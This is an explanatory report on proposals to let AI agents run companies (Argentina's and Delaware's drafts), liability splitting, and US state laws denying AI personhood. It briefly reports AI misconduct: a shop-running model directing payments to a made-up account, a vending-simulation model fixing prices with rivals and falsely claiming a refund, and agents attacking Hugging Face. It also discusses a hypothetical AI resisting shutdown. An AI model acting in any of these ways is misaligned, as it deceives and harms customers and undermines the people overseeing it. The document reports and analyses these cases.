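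The change may still allow a fully automated company, although El Día concluded that it doesn't. Bullrich spoke of "responsables físicos", meaning human beings, but also said that the management body should include at least one legal person able to control the automated systems. A company is a legal person, so unless the final wording requires a human, one company could supervise another, and the supervisor might also be automated.

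A rival bill in Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, includes human responsibility in its title, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*. It also covers automated companies, and is intended to identify their real owners and protect third parties.

### Delaware's draft

Delaware is the legal home of more than two million companies, including over two-thirds of the Fortune 500. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company "without routine human supervision or intervention". The state would allow AICs only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial lasting 30 months.

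Each AIC has exactly one member. In the trial, the member must be an organisation registered in Delaware, such as a company or a trust, and must name a human as its contact. The member can replace the AI agent, retrain it or close the AIC at any time. If the AIC loses its agent, the member has 30 days to find another and must run the business itself in the meantime.

The drafters seem to have had Bayern in mind. An AIC that loses its member dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot change this. An AIC also cannot be the member of another AIC, which blocks the simplest way for two companies to own each other.

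A committee that includes the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, or their delegates, would decide who takes part. Applicants can ask for exemptions from particular state laws, but the agency that enforces a law can veto an exemption, and criminal and consumer protection laws apply in full. Before any deal, the AIC has to tell the other side that Delaware does not endorse it, when the test ends and where to complain. Each test can last up to 24 months.

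The draft lets an AIC test its business only with a "counterparty", which an easily missed definition limits to entities, and entities do not include individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC supply a supermarket but not sell to individual shoppers. This would protect consumers well, but it may be unintended, since other parts of the draft discuss consumer complaints.

The draft also deals with a problem that the Singapore judges left open in *Quoine*. It presumes that an AIC knows any fact that its AI agent holds or can derive from its training and abilities, and that the agent intends the foreseeable results of what it does. If an AIC's agent bought hundreds of printers at an obviously mistaken price, the company could not argue that no human had noticed the mistake. The presumption may be too broad, because a large language model can derive a great deal from its training.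 A court would have to decide whether an AIC "knows" the contents of every patent its agent once processed.

### Who pays when an AIC does harm

Spotlight Delaware (2026), a local news site, asked the draft's main author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, why anyone would join the trial. He pointed to the liability shield, and compared it to the one that any LLC gives its owners. The AIC's debts are its own. In return, it must be "adequately capitalized", which means all of the following:

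- It has enough capital for its business and can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its total assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by at least a minimum amount that the secretary of state sets.
- It holds at least that minimum in cash or something close to cash.

The member loses the liability shield if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or lets it do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose. The member can also be liable for the actions of the AIC's AI agent if the AIC was short of capital when it caused the harm. Insurance is optional, and the only clause on it is about cover for people who face claims because they are or were the member.

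The draft is unclear about the most important case, in which an AIC causes more harm than it can pay for, though the legislature could settle this with one more sentence. A member must add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors can enforce this. If an AIC with $1 million causes $10 million of harm, its liabilities exceed its assets by $9 million. Read literally, the duty requires the member to put in that $9 million plus the minimum capital, which leaves no limited liability. But another clause protects the member from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would probably try to preserve limited liability, since the trial makes little sense without it, and read the duty as one to keep the company properly funded before anything goes wrong.

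Even the generous reading helps victims only if the member has money. An applicant must prove that it is itself adequately capitalized, but the member can be an LLC with few assets beyond what it needs to be admitted.

| | Argentina's draft, May 2026 | Delaware's draft, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who stands behind the company | One or more members, possibly other companies; since August, a promise of a responsible human or legal person | One Delaware organisation, with a human contact |
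| Capital | No special minimum in the article on automated companies | A minimum set by the secretary of state, and enough for the business |
| Insurance | No special duty | Optional |
| Who pays for harm | The company, unless a court disregards it | The company, and the member in some cases |
| Stage | In Senate committee on 20 August | Not introduced by 19 November |

### Fees and rival jurisdictions

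Delaware's officials have been open about wanting to be early. When a state resolution started the project, State Senator Stephanie Hansen said it would put Delaware "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News. In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the project.

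Money is a large part of Delaware's motive. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", Spotlight Delaware reported. The trial would not produce that benefit, because even 20,000 AICs paying $1,000 a year each would raise the state's company income by only 1%. The benefit would come later, if AICs became an ordinary type of company and usually incorporated in Delaware. The state also has existing business to protect, since Elon Musk and others have attacked its reputation as a place to incorporate.

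Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, give a more public-spirited reason. They argue that AI agents will trade regardless of what the law says, and that if the United States doesn't offer them a careful legal home, they will move offshore to anonymous systems that no court can reach. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company that leads the state's partnership with industry on the AIC. The catch, according to Stan (2026) in *Delaware AIC*, is that both authors have a stake in the plan, since Patibanda-Sanchez would run it and Nay founded the firm that is building it.

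The offshore argument has some merit, but it is weaker than it sounds. Someone who wants to avoid courts gains little from a Delaware company that must log every action and give its name to the attorney general. The trial would attract people who are willing to follow rules in exchange for legal protection, and they are unlikely to disappear. Offshore companies also want American customers, and states can set conditions for selling to those customers.

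Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a program's deals already bind whoever uses it. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, therefore overstated the accountability gap when he argued that AI agents already make transactions and that nobody is clearly accountable when things go wrong. An AIC would move responsibility from the user to a company with limited funds.

The plan has met federal resistance. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer on 26 October to request documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The bill was still a draft on 19 November and had not been introduced, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Legislators expect to take it up in 2027, and it will need three-fifths of each house because it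 imposes a tax. Some other states, by contrast, have been barring AI systems from personhood.

### What happens when AI runs a shop

An AI-run company needs an AI system that can run a business. Anthropic began testing whether its models could do this in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

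The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Customers talked the model into discounts. It bought metal cubes as a novelty item and sold them at a loss. It did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

Later in 2025 Anthropic repeated the experiment with newer models, better record-keeping tools and a second AI agent as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped selling at a loss, and it opened branches in New York and London. But the AI running it was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance until someone pointed out that a 1958 federal law bans trading in onion futures. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal*, who had a version of the shop in their newsroom, persuaded its AI to give away nearly everything, including a games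 console, and the shop lost more than $1,000.

In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year of running a vending machine, a record at the time. It did so partly by agreeing prices with competing machines and by telling a customer that it had sent a refund when it had not. A human manager who fixed prices with real competitors could go to prison. The early models were bad at business because they were too obliging, and this later one did better partly by being less honest, which makes it harder to decide what an AI-run company should be liable for.

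Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, has been open to the public since April 2026. An AI agent called Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations, hires the human employees and posts monthly updates on the shop's blog, according to Quinn. The shop is the closest existing match for the kind of company Delaware envisions, and it needs no new law because a human-run company backs it. However, its sales to ordinary shoppers would seem to exclude it from Delaware's trial.

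The Remote Labor Index covers a broader range of work than shopkeeping. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and data analyses, which had taken human professionals an average of about 29 hours each. An AI agent passes a project if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent they tested passed 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for the next-best models in its comparison.

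That is a steep rise in thirteen months, but agents still fail on more than half of the projects, and the index tests only whether an agent can do a job that a client has already specified. A manager also has to find clients, keep the accounts and know when to refuse an order. But a business doesn't need to succeed every time to make money. If an attempt costs a few dollars and a success earns several hundred, a company could refund every dissatisfied client and still do well. Its commercial success would then be weak evidence of how safely it treats the people it deals with.

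AI-run companies therefore look feasible for narrow businesses with patient owners, and premature for any that could seriously harm people. A supervised trial suits that situation. But Delaware's draft sets no standard of competence for the AI manager, whereas Britain will authorise a self-driving car only if it meets a standard of careful driving. The committee has to judge whether the applicant understands the business, has a good plan for monitoring and ending the test, and can protect counterparties if it fails. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz answered "fair enough", and added that he didn't think a company would do it.

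### Twenty small companies instead of one

Limited liability creates a further problem that better AI would not solve. Suppose a company has $1 million and causes $10 million of harm. It pays everything it has, and the victim recovers 10% of the loss. Now suppose the owner had first split the same business into 20 companies with $50,000 each. Only the company that did the harm has to pay, and the victim recovers 0.5%. In general, if a business with capital K splits evenly into n companies and one of them causes a larger harm H, the victim recovers

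K / (n × H).

Splitting also gives the owner less reason to be careful, as the small fund did for the robot manufacturer that left out a safety sensor. If the harm has a 1% chance of happening each year, splitting cuts the owner's expected annual loss from $10,000 to $500, so the owner no longer saves money by spending $5,000 on testing that would prevent it.

Human businesses do this too. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian run over by a New York taxi alleged that its owner ran a fleet through ten companies, each with one or two taxis and the minimum insurance that the law required. New York's highest court held that dividing the fleet this way was not enough to make the owner personally liable. The objection that a legal person without assets can't compensate anybody is therefore not new in principle, but AI makes it cheaper to run many such companies. Each taxi company needs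 its own books and somebody to manage it, whereas an owner can copy an AI manager for almost nothing.

Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) describes how Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, analyzes the effect of this on capital rules. He finds that a minimum capital requirement for each company loses its force because owners can respond by making the companies smaller. Owners keep most of the protection even if each company contains a few units of the business instead of one.

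The problem is worse if all 20 companies run on the same model, because a single defect can then make them all cause harm in the same week. If each caused $10 million of harm, victims would claim $200 million from companies that own $1 million between them. Insurance doesn't easily fix this, because insurers rely on most customers not having an accident at the same time.

Zucca also criticises capital rules that aim at solvency, such as the European requirement that an insurer hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. The rule doesn't cover a defect that would cause a disaster once in 500 years. A company that prevents such a defect must still hold the same amount of capital, so it gets almost no reward for doing so.

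The model's developer is best placed to prevent a shared defect but now bears only a small part of the harm. Zucca compares the developer to a bank that bundles its loans and sells them on. Regulators make such banks keep at least 5% of the risk so that they have some reason to lend carefully. In Zucca's analysis, an AI developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the AI-run companies can't pay. He proposes that companies under common control be liable for each other's harm, and that developers be liable for defects in their models and hold capital to cover that liability.

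These results are theoretical and assume that owners split their businesses whenever it pays. Some will not bother, or will worry about their reputation. But Argentina's draft has little to stop those who do split, apart from judges' power to disregard a company. Delaware's draft does more to stop them, because the committee sees every application and can turn down the twentieth AIC from the same owner, who would also owe $20,000 a year in tax. Both safeguards depend on the trial being small. If Delaware later made AICs an ordinary type of company, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes, nobody would review each one, and $20,000 a year is cheap protection for a business that might otherwise lose $1 million.

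Gervais and Nay, writing on Technical.ly, took a more relaxed view of AI-run LLCs. They noted that businesses routinely require one another to carry liability insurance, and that an AI system tasked with keeping its company insured would have an incentive to obey the law. This is a fair point about trading partners, who can refuse to deal with an uninsured company, but a pedestrian can't check a delivery robot's insurance before it hits him. Compulsory insurance, scaled to the possible harm rather than the company's size, would protect both, as long as insurers could bear the losses from the shared defects.

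### Property as a reason to keep the peace

All of this treats the AI system as a manager of other people's money. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make the more radical argument that sufficiently capable AI systems should be allowed to hold property, make contracts and bring lawsuits for themselves. They defend these rights on grounds of human safety rather than fairness to machines.

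The argument starts from a future AI system whose goals conflict with ours. Humans may want to switch it off or retrain it, and it may want to prevent that. If the system can own nothing and nobody can make it a binding promise, each side has a reason to strike first. In an invented example, each side gets 2 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

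If contracts let the two sides trade, and trade is worth 2 more to each, then peace is worth 4 to each side and a surprise attack is still worth only 3 to the attacker. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so rights don't guarantee peace, but they make it stable once both sides expect it. Salib and Goldstein think promises to treat AI systems kindly would not have the same effect, because humans could break them whenever it suited them, whereas both sides have an interest in continuing a profitable trade.

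Neither Argentina's automated company nor Delaware's AIC would produce this effect. The profits belong to the human or corporate members, who can withdraw the money and replace the manager. The AI system gains nothing that it could lose by misbehaving. The same is true of the A-corp, which humans would own.

Giving AI systems property of their own would supply the missing incentive, but money buys computing power, services and influence, and a system with hostile goals could save up before it acted. The argument also depends on humans having something worth trading for, which may stop being true if AI systems come to do everything better and more cheaply. Hoel and Aguirre take the opposing side in *The Rights Monster* (November 2026). Zucca's work on splitting gives one reason to hesitate even if Salib and Goldstein are right about incentives. A contract is a promise by a particular party,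 and a system that can copy itself for almost nothing could leave its debts with one copy and its money with another.

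## State laws that deny AI legal personhood

While Delaware officials were drafting a law for companies run by AI, legislators in other states were trying to bar AI systems from ever becoming legal persons. No American court or legislature had offered AI that status. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022, and laws in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

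### Rivers, orangutans and a tractor

In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican member of Idaho's House of Representatives, introduced a bill to deny personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reconstructs the debate from recordings of the hearings. Nichols soon had to replace the bill, apparently because its wording could have covered humans, who are animals, and companies, which are arguably inanimate objects. The second version added the word "nonhuman" and a clause protecting companies.

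Nichols told senators that the farming industry had brought the issue to her because it feared that personhood for animals would interfere with its business. When asked, she said no one in Idaho was seeking such a status, and she called her bill "proactive". Her examples came from elsewhere and included an orangutan that had supposedly brought its personhood to Florida and a planned robot brothel in Texas that would give its machines workers' rights. Liebman, a law professor who works on animal rights, calls the sponsors' examples apocryphal. On the Senate floor, James Patrick said of machines that he loved his tractor and his car, but "they don't count".

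The governor signed the bill on 31 March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bill included AI in its list of things denied legal personhood, though hardly anyone had AI in mind.

Utah's 2024 law has a similar history. A constituent suggested it to Walt Brooks, a Republican representative, who at first found it silly to define a person in law. He then read that environmentalists were "arming themselves" with legal personhood. Opponents at the hearing wanted legal personhood to remain an option for the shrinking Great Salt Lake, and cited a survey in which 60% of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting it. The law denies personhood to eleven kinds of thing, including AI, land, weather and astronomical objects.

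Legislators in other states copied the list. Tony Rost, director of the organisation The Harder Problem, found it word for word in bills from Washington, South Carolina and Missouri, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. The Washington bill followed a local vote to give the Snohomish River legal rights.

North Dakota's 2023 bill was originally the broadest of all, since it would have denied personhood even to companies and government bodies. Legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for the state's statutes, which covers individuals, organisations and government bodies and excludes AI, animals, inanimate objects and the environment. AI Frontiers counts this as a ban on AI personhood. Liebman does not, and his reading is better, because judges use the definition to interpret the word in other statutes and the state can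 still create some status for AI later.

### Tennessee

The newest law is also a definition, but it deals only with machines. Michele Reneau and Mark Pody, both Republicans, filed the bill in February 2025, and it passed. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site whose entry for the bill dates from 2025, records votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6 and shows the Senate version becoming Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026. The law firm Orrick gives 23 April as the date it took effect. Accounts from 2026 differ on what happened to the bill, and The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending.

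The sources also differ on what the law contains. LegiList's *SB 837* describes a bill that defined "person", "human being", "life" and "natural person", and Orrick's summary mentions all four terms. The summary of the law as enacted, which FastDemocracy reproduces, mentions only the definition of "person", which excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine". The longer description probably reflects the bill before legislators amended it.

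### Bills about sentience, marriage and management

The bills that drew national attention go much further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. An AI system could not be a legal person, marry, own property, manage a company or bear liability. The comedian Stephen Colbert mocked the marriage clause on television. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1462*, from earlier in 2025, has nearly the same provisions.

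Ohio's proposed H.B. 469 defines AI to include any software that can simulate humanlike learning or problem solving, even by following fixed rules. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, pointed out that this would cover spellcheckers and satellite navigation (Route Fifty, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). The bill also defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that an AI system's makers did not program, but never uses the term again, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

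The property clause is more troublesome because it assigns whatever an AI system earns to "the person responsible" for developing, deploying or operating it, and several people can fit that description. If a shopkeeper uses a rented model to trade shares, the developer, the company renting out the model and the shopkeeper all qualify, and the bill doesn't specify whose claim comes first. The bill is also unclear about liability. Claggett promised not to blame developers when somebody misuses sound software, and one clause includes that protection. But another clause makes "the owner or user" answer for misuse, and the bill's definition of an owner includes whoever created the system.

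| State | Effect on AI systems | Latest stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | Denies them personhood | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Leaves them out of the word "person" | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise their personhood | Law since March 2024 |
| Tennessee | Leaves them out of the word "person" | Law since April 2026 |
| Ohio | Declares them non-sentient; bars personhood, marriage, property, management and liability | In a House committee; no hearing since November 2025, as of July 2026 |
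| Missouri | Much the same as Ohio | Senate hearing in March 2026; not enacted |
| Wisconsin | Declares them not conscious; bars personhood, marriage, property and company office | Died in 2026 without a vote in the Assembly |
| Oklahoma | Denies them personhood | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate in 2026 |
| Kentucky | Denies them personhood; bars their use as a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |

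Ohio's bill lapses at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it. Wisconsin's had one committee hearing, on 4 February, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 959* (2026). All three AI bills from Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, passed the House but went no further. He told HPPR that he would look for ways to bring some of the ideas back (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states*, 2026). The Regulatory Review describes his personhood measure as a bill about consciousness, though Maynard mentions only personhood when he describes it.

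Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, introduced the Kentucky proposal (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). A Democratic senator also co-sponsored Wisconsin's companion bill (PRIA, *WI SB932*). Liebman traces the Idaho and Utah laws to the conservative politics and theology of their sponsors, Nichols and Brooks. That explanation fits them but is too narrow to account for Kentucky's proposal or Tennessee's 93 to 2 vote.

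### The sponsors' reasons

Sponsors most often cite accountability as their reason. Claggett wants courts to hold that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Maynard told SAN that he wanted to act early so that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI" (*States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*).

Air Canada came close to making this argument about its chatbot, so the fear has some basis, but the airline lost without a law denying AI personhood. Preventing an AI system from being liable also does not make anyone else liable. None of the four enacted laws includes a rule on who pays, so someone injured by an AI system in Utah must still prove that a human or company was at fault or sold a defective product. The University of Miami law professor Michael Froomkin told SAN that settling whether a chatbot is a product or a service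 would help more, because the liability rules for the two differ so much.

Business groups attacked the liability rules in Ohio's and Missouri's bills. TechNet, whose members include leading AI firms, said Ohio's rules posed "an existential risk" to developers and that product liability law already covered bad design. Scott replied that product liability law generally doesn't cover software. In Missouri, the Chamber of Commerce warned that the bill would deter investment and might conflict with President Trump's December 2025 order against burdensome state AI rules (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). Mike Moon, the bill's sponsor, saw no conflict with the order.

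Camuel's proposal is meant to prevent people from escaping responsibility for a crime because they used AI to commit it (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). Criminal law already treats someone who commits a crime through a tool as the offender. A rule about people who use AI for crime would not cover the harder case in which nobody intended a crime, as seems to have happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

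Other reasons are religious. Maynard said that rights come from the Creator, not from government, and that people must never raise machines to their own status, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). Claggett cites *imago Dei*, the doctrine that God made human beings in his image. "It makes no difference the ability of a donkey to speak," he told reporters, perhaps referring to the talking donkey in the Book of Numbers. On this view, the exclusion does not depend on ability, so improvements in AI could not make it out of date. Ohio's definition applies this idea by covering AI systems whether or not anyone calls them "artificial superintelligence".

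Reneau and Pody also wanted to protect "God-created life", and added a concern for children. The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites teenagers who died by suicide after forming attachments to chatbots. A definition of "person" seems unlikely to protect teenagers, since it doesn't change what a chatbot may say to a child. Maynard more sensibly put his protections for minors in a separate bill. Tennessee also has a better-targeted law, in force since July 2026, that fines companies $5,000 per violation for advertising an AI system as a mental health professional.

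Publicity stunts helped to produce these statutes. The same Tennessee release mentions AI chief executives and chatbots standing for office, and Claggett showed a reporter a post about a Japanese woman who had married her AI boyfriend. These events, like the algorithm VITAL's seat on a Hong Kong board, had little or no legal effect. The marriage had no force in Japanese law, and the best-known American candidate, in Cheyenne, Wyoming, was a man who promised to let a chatbot decide for him.

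### Whom the laws bind

These laws stop judges from recognising an AI system as a legal person. American judges develop the common law case by case, so one might someday have done this without waiting for a legislature. According to AI Frontiers, preventing this is the laws' main effect. Such a ruling was already unlikely, given how judges ruled in the chimpanzee cases. The laws took no legal rights or duties from any AI system, because none had any.

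Utah's law is the most explicit about whom it binds: courts, the legislature, local governments, and agencies that make rules or decide cases. It doesn't bind private parties, so a Utah firm can still call its software a chief executive and let it place orders. Idaho's law doesn't specify who is barred from granting personhood, but it is in the chapter of the code on parties to lawsuits, so it matters mostly to courts. Neither state can decide who is an inventor under the federal Patent Act or a person under the US Constitution.

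The scope of Utah's ban is less clear. The statute defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another legal person, which could mean all of those rights and obligations or any one of them. North Dakota's abandoned ban expressly covered "any right personhood entails", but Utah's has no such phrase. During the Utah debate, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to be functional without making it a person. If he is right, Utah could also protect AI systems from cruelty without amending the statute, should that ever make sense. It still could not create anything like the European Parliament's electronic person, which would have had to pay for the damage it caused.

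The Nonhuman Rights Project, which had brought the chimpanzee cases, sued Utah in January 2025, arguing among other things that the law violates the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case that May, ruling that it was not a matter courts could decide. The dismissal left untested whether a legislature may tell judges whom to recognise as legal persons.

### Consciousness by statute

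A legislature can decide whether an AI system is a legal person, but whether the system has experiences is a question of fact. The law refuses personhood to chimpanzees and grants it to companies. A state could likewise refuse it to a conscious machine or grant it to an unconscious one without contradiction.

One section of Ohio's bill declares AI systems non-sentient, denies them legal personhood, and bars anyone from considering them conscious. If the bill passed, an Ohio judge would have to disregard any later evidence that an AI system could suffer.

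The declaration about sentience does nothing for accountability, which is the bill's main purpose. Employers are liable for harm their employees do at work, even though employees are conscious. If Claggett deleted the declaration, the owner of an AI system would be just as liable. Scott suggested replacing "sentience" with "consciousness" on the ground that animals are sentient but not rational decision-makers. The legislature would still be ruling on a scientific question it doesn't need to answer.

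Rost objects that the science isn't settled. Legislatures often write scientific findings into law, as when they define death or intoxication, but in those cases they can rely on broad agreement. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Although the survey is weak evidence about machines, because AI researchers have no special expertise in consciousness, it is good evidence that Ohio has no consensus to write into law. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, but he objects to a declaration that has no expiry date and covers every future system.

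He also fears that such laws will discourage research, as happened after Congress barred a federal health agency in 1996 from using certain funds to promote gun control. Funding for research on gun violence fell by 96%. The comparison is strained because Congress controlled that agency's budget and cut it in the same year, whereas Ohio is not a major funder of research on machine consciousness.

The statutes in Idaho and Utah don't mention consciousness, and neither does the definition North Dakota adopted or the summary of Tennessee's law. Critics sometimes write as if every exclusion law settled the scientific question of whether AI is conscious, but that complaint applies only to the bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin, none of which has passed.

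### A rule made early

Pody defended Tennessee's law as a way to draw the line "while AI is still in its infancy". A serious argument for acting early is that a mistaken ban does less damage than a mistaken grant of personhood. Nobody makes a living from AI personhood now. If a state granted it, companies would put assets in the names of AI systems, lenders would rely on them, and the state would collect fees, as Delaware hopes to do from AI-run companies. All of them would then lobby to keep the status, and courts might protect the AI systems' property as they protect anyone else's. By contrast, a later legislature can repeal a ban by an ordinary vote. Even Utah's law, which names the legislature among the bodies it binds, can be repealed this way, because one legislature can't stop the next from changing a statute.

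AI Frontiers answers that statutes are hard to undo in practice. Few politicians would campaign for the rights of machines, so a ban could outlast its reasons by decades. A ban would also rule out experiments such as Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property so that they have something to lose. The article suggests narrower bans, on AI voting or on marriage between humans and AI, and small trials of limited legal status. Rost would add a ten-year expiry date to each law, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. He considers Britain's standing committee on animal sentience a better model than legislating which species qualify. The British Act does list the animals it covers, but it lets a minister add more invertebrates, which is the kind of flexibility he wants.

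Both sides tend to forget that the law already doesn't recognize AI systems as persons. Without an exclusion law, an AI system in Ohio still has no rights, and changing that would take a bold judge or a new statute. Passing the rule early therefore adds little protection, and it sacrifices little unless a judge was about to act. The law's defenders would lose almost nothing by adding an expiry date, because if they are right about AI, a legislature ten years from now can renew the law as easily as the current one passed it.

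Liebman complains that the arguments for these laws are incoherent. Non-human legal persons already exist, yet Brooks said his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". Kennedy denied that companies are persons, although Utah's code treats them as such. These are good criticisms of the speeches but weaker criticisms of the statutes, because if a legislature can make almost anything a legal person, it can also decline to.

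### An AI-run company in Utah or Idaho

Suppose Delaware passes its draft, and a firm forms one of the proposed AI-run companies to resell restaurant equipment. The AI agent that manages the company tries to rent a warehouse in Salt Lake City and another in Boise.

In Utah the company would register as an out-of-state business. The exclusion law forbids officials to recognise legal personhood in AI, but they would be recognising a company, whose member is a Delaware organisation. The AI agent would hold the position of a manager, whose legal status is separate from the company's, so Utah would not have to treat the agent as a person. Under the uniform company statutes that Utah and Idaho have both drawn on, a state can't turn away an out-of-state LLC just because its home state has different rules. The lease would bind the company even if only software had agreed to it. If the rent went unpaid,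 the landlord would sue the company, which would answer through a human lawyer.

Idaho's wording is more awkward because the clause protecting companies covers business entities that Idaho law recognised "prior to July 1, 2022", and Delaware's new type of company would not exist before 2027. The date matters only if the ban applies to companies at all, which it would if a company is an "inanimate object", as Nichols seems to have feared. The clause must protect types of company, not just the individual companies that existed on that date, because otherwise every company incorporated in Idaho since then would lack legal standing. The Delaware firm could argue that its company is a variety of LLC, a type Idaho recognised long before 2022, or avoid the argument by forming an ordinary LLC whose human member promises to follow the software.

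Linda Halsey argued in 2024, in an article that Liebman cites, that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of companies operated through AI. The conflict seems smaller than she suggests for any company with a member. It would be real for Bayern's LLC with no members, where an opponent could argue that the company is only the program under another name. Neither state's law specifies whether a judge should treat the company as the program in such a case.

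Ohio's bill would be an obstacle because it would void the appointment of an AI system as a manager of any legal entity, including companies formed in other states. American courts usually leave a company's internal affairs to the state that created it, so a judge would have to choose between that state's law and Ohio's. If Ohio's prevailed, the company would still exist in Ohio but would have no manager there, and its member would have to step in before it could safely sign a lease.

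## Predictions and explanations of when legal status comes

The sponsors of exclusion laws acted on a forecast that a court or legislature might otherwise treat AI systems as persons. Such forecasts date back to at least 1964, when the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that the civil rights of robots might become a real problem "much faster than any of us now expect", as Harris (2022) recounts in *The History of AI Rights Research*. Later writers added stages and dates, so their forecasts can be checked.

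### Forecasts from the 1980s

In *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (1981), the Israeli political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig was mainly interested in what the law should do when an intelligent machine causes harm. He listed a sequence of legal categories for robots (product liability, dangerous animals, slavery, diminished capacity, childhood and agency) and expected the law to move towards the higher ones as machines gained abilities. In a passage that McNally and Inayatullah quote in *The Rights of Robots*, he called the step from product to dangerous animal the critical one. A court that took it would be crediting the machine with consciousness and perhaps some free will, and "afterwards", he wrote, "further jurisprudential evolution becomes inevitable".

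The law hasn't followed that order. Programs got something close to the agency category early, when American states adopted rules from 1999 on that let software form contracts for its user. Lehman-Wilzig had seen that this would be easy because, under the common law, an agent needs no legal capacity of its own, so even a slave or an infant could act for someone else. But programs skipped the categories in between, and in 2024 the EU returned to the first category by defining software as a product. Pagallo (2018) complains that scholars and policymakers often confuse legal agency with legal personhood. The 1981 sequence encourages that confusion, because it puts agency near the end of a progression to personhood.

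Lehman-Wilzig also overrated the machines of his time. He listed curiosity, self-recognition and reproduction among the abilities that machines had, or that theorists had proved they could have. For self-recognition he cited a 1953 book by W. Grey Walter, whose small wheeled robots reacted to their own lamps reflected in a mirror. The evidence for reproduction was a mathematical result by John von Neumann, and nobody had built a machine that could reproduce itself.

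Twenty-five years later, Lehman-Wilzig (2007) was more cautious. In a lecture, he expected machines' powers to develop gradually and argued that their rights and duties should go "hand in hand with their capabilities". He gave the example of children, whom medieval Europe treated largely as little adults who could work and face nearly full punishment. Their lives improved as the law took autonomy away from them. He also explained that under Jewish law a master was not liable for injuries his slave caused, because the slave understood the consequences. If a court reasoned this way about an AI agent, its owner would escape liability, which is what the sponsors of exclusion laws say they fear.

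In *The Legal Rights of Robots*, Freitas (1985) asked how long the law could lag behind technology. He predicted that robots that climbed stairs, washed dishes and obeyed spoken commands would be widely available by 2005, and that most new homes would offer a household robot by 2010. The household robots people bought in 2010 were mostly vacuum cleaners. Freitas also quoted a sociologist who expected marriages between people and robots within twenty years.

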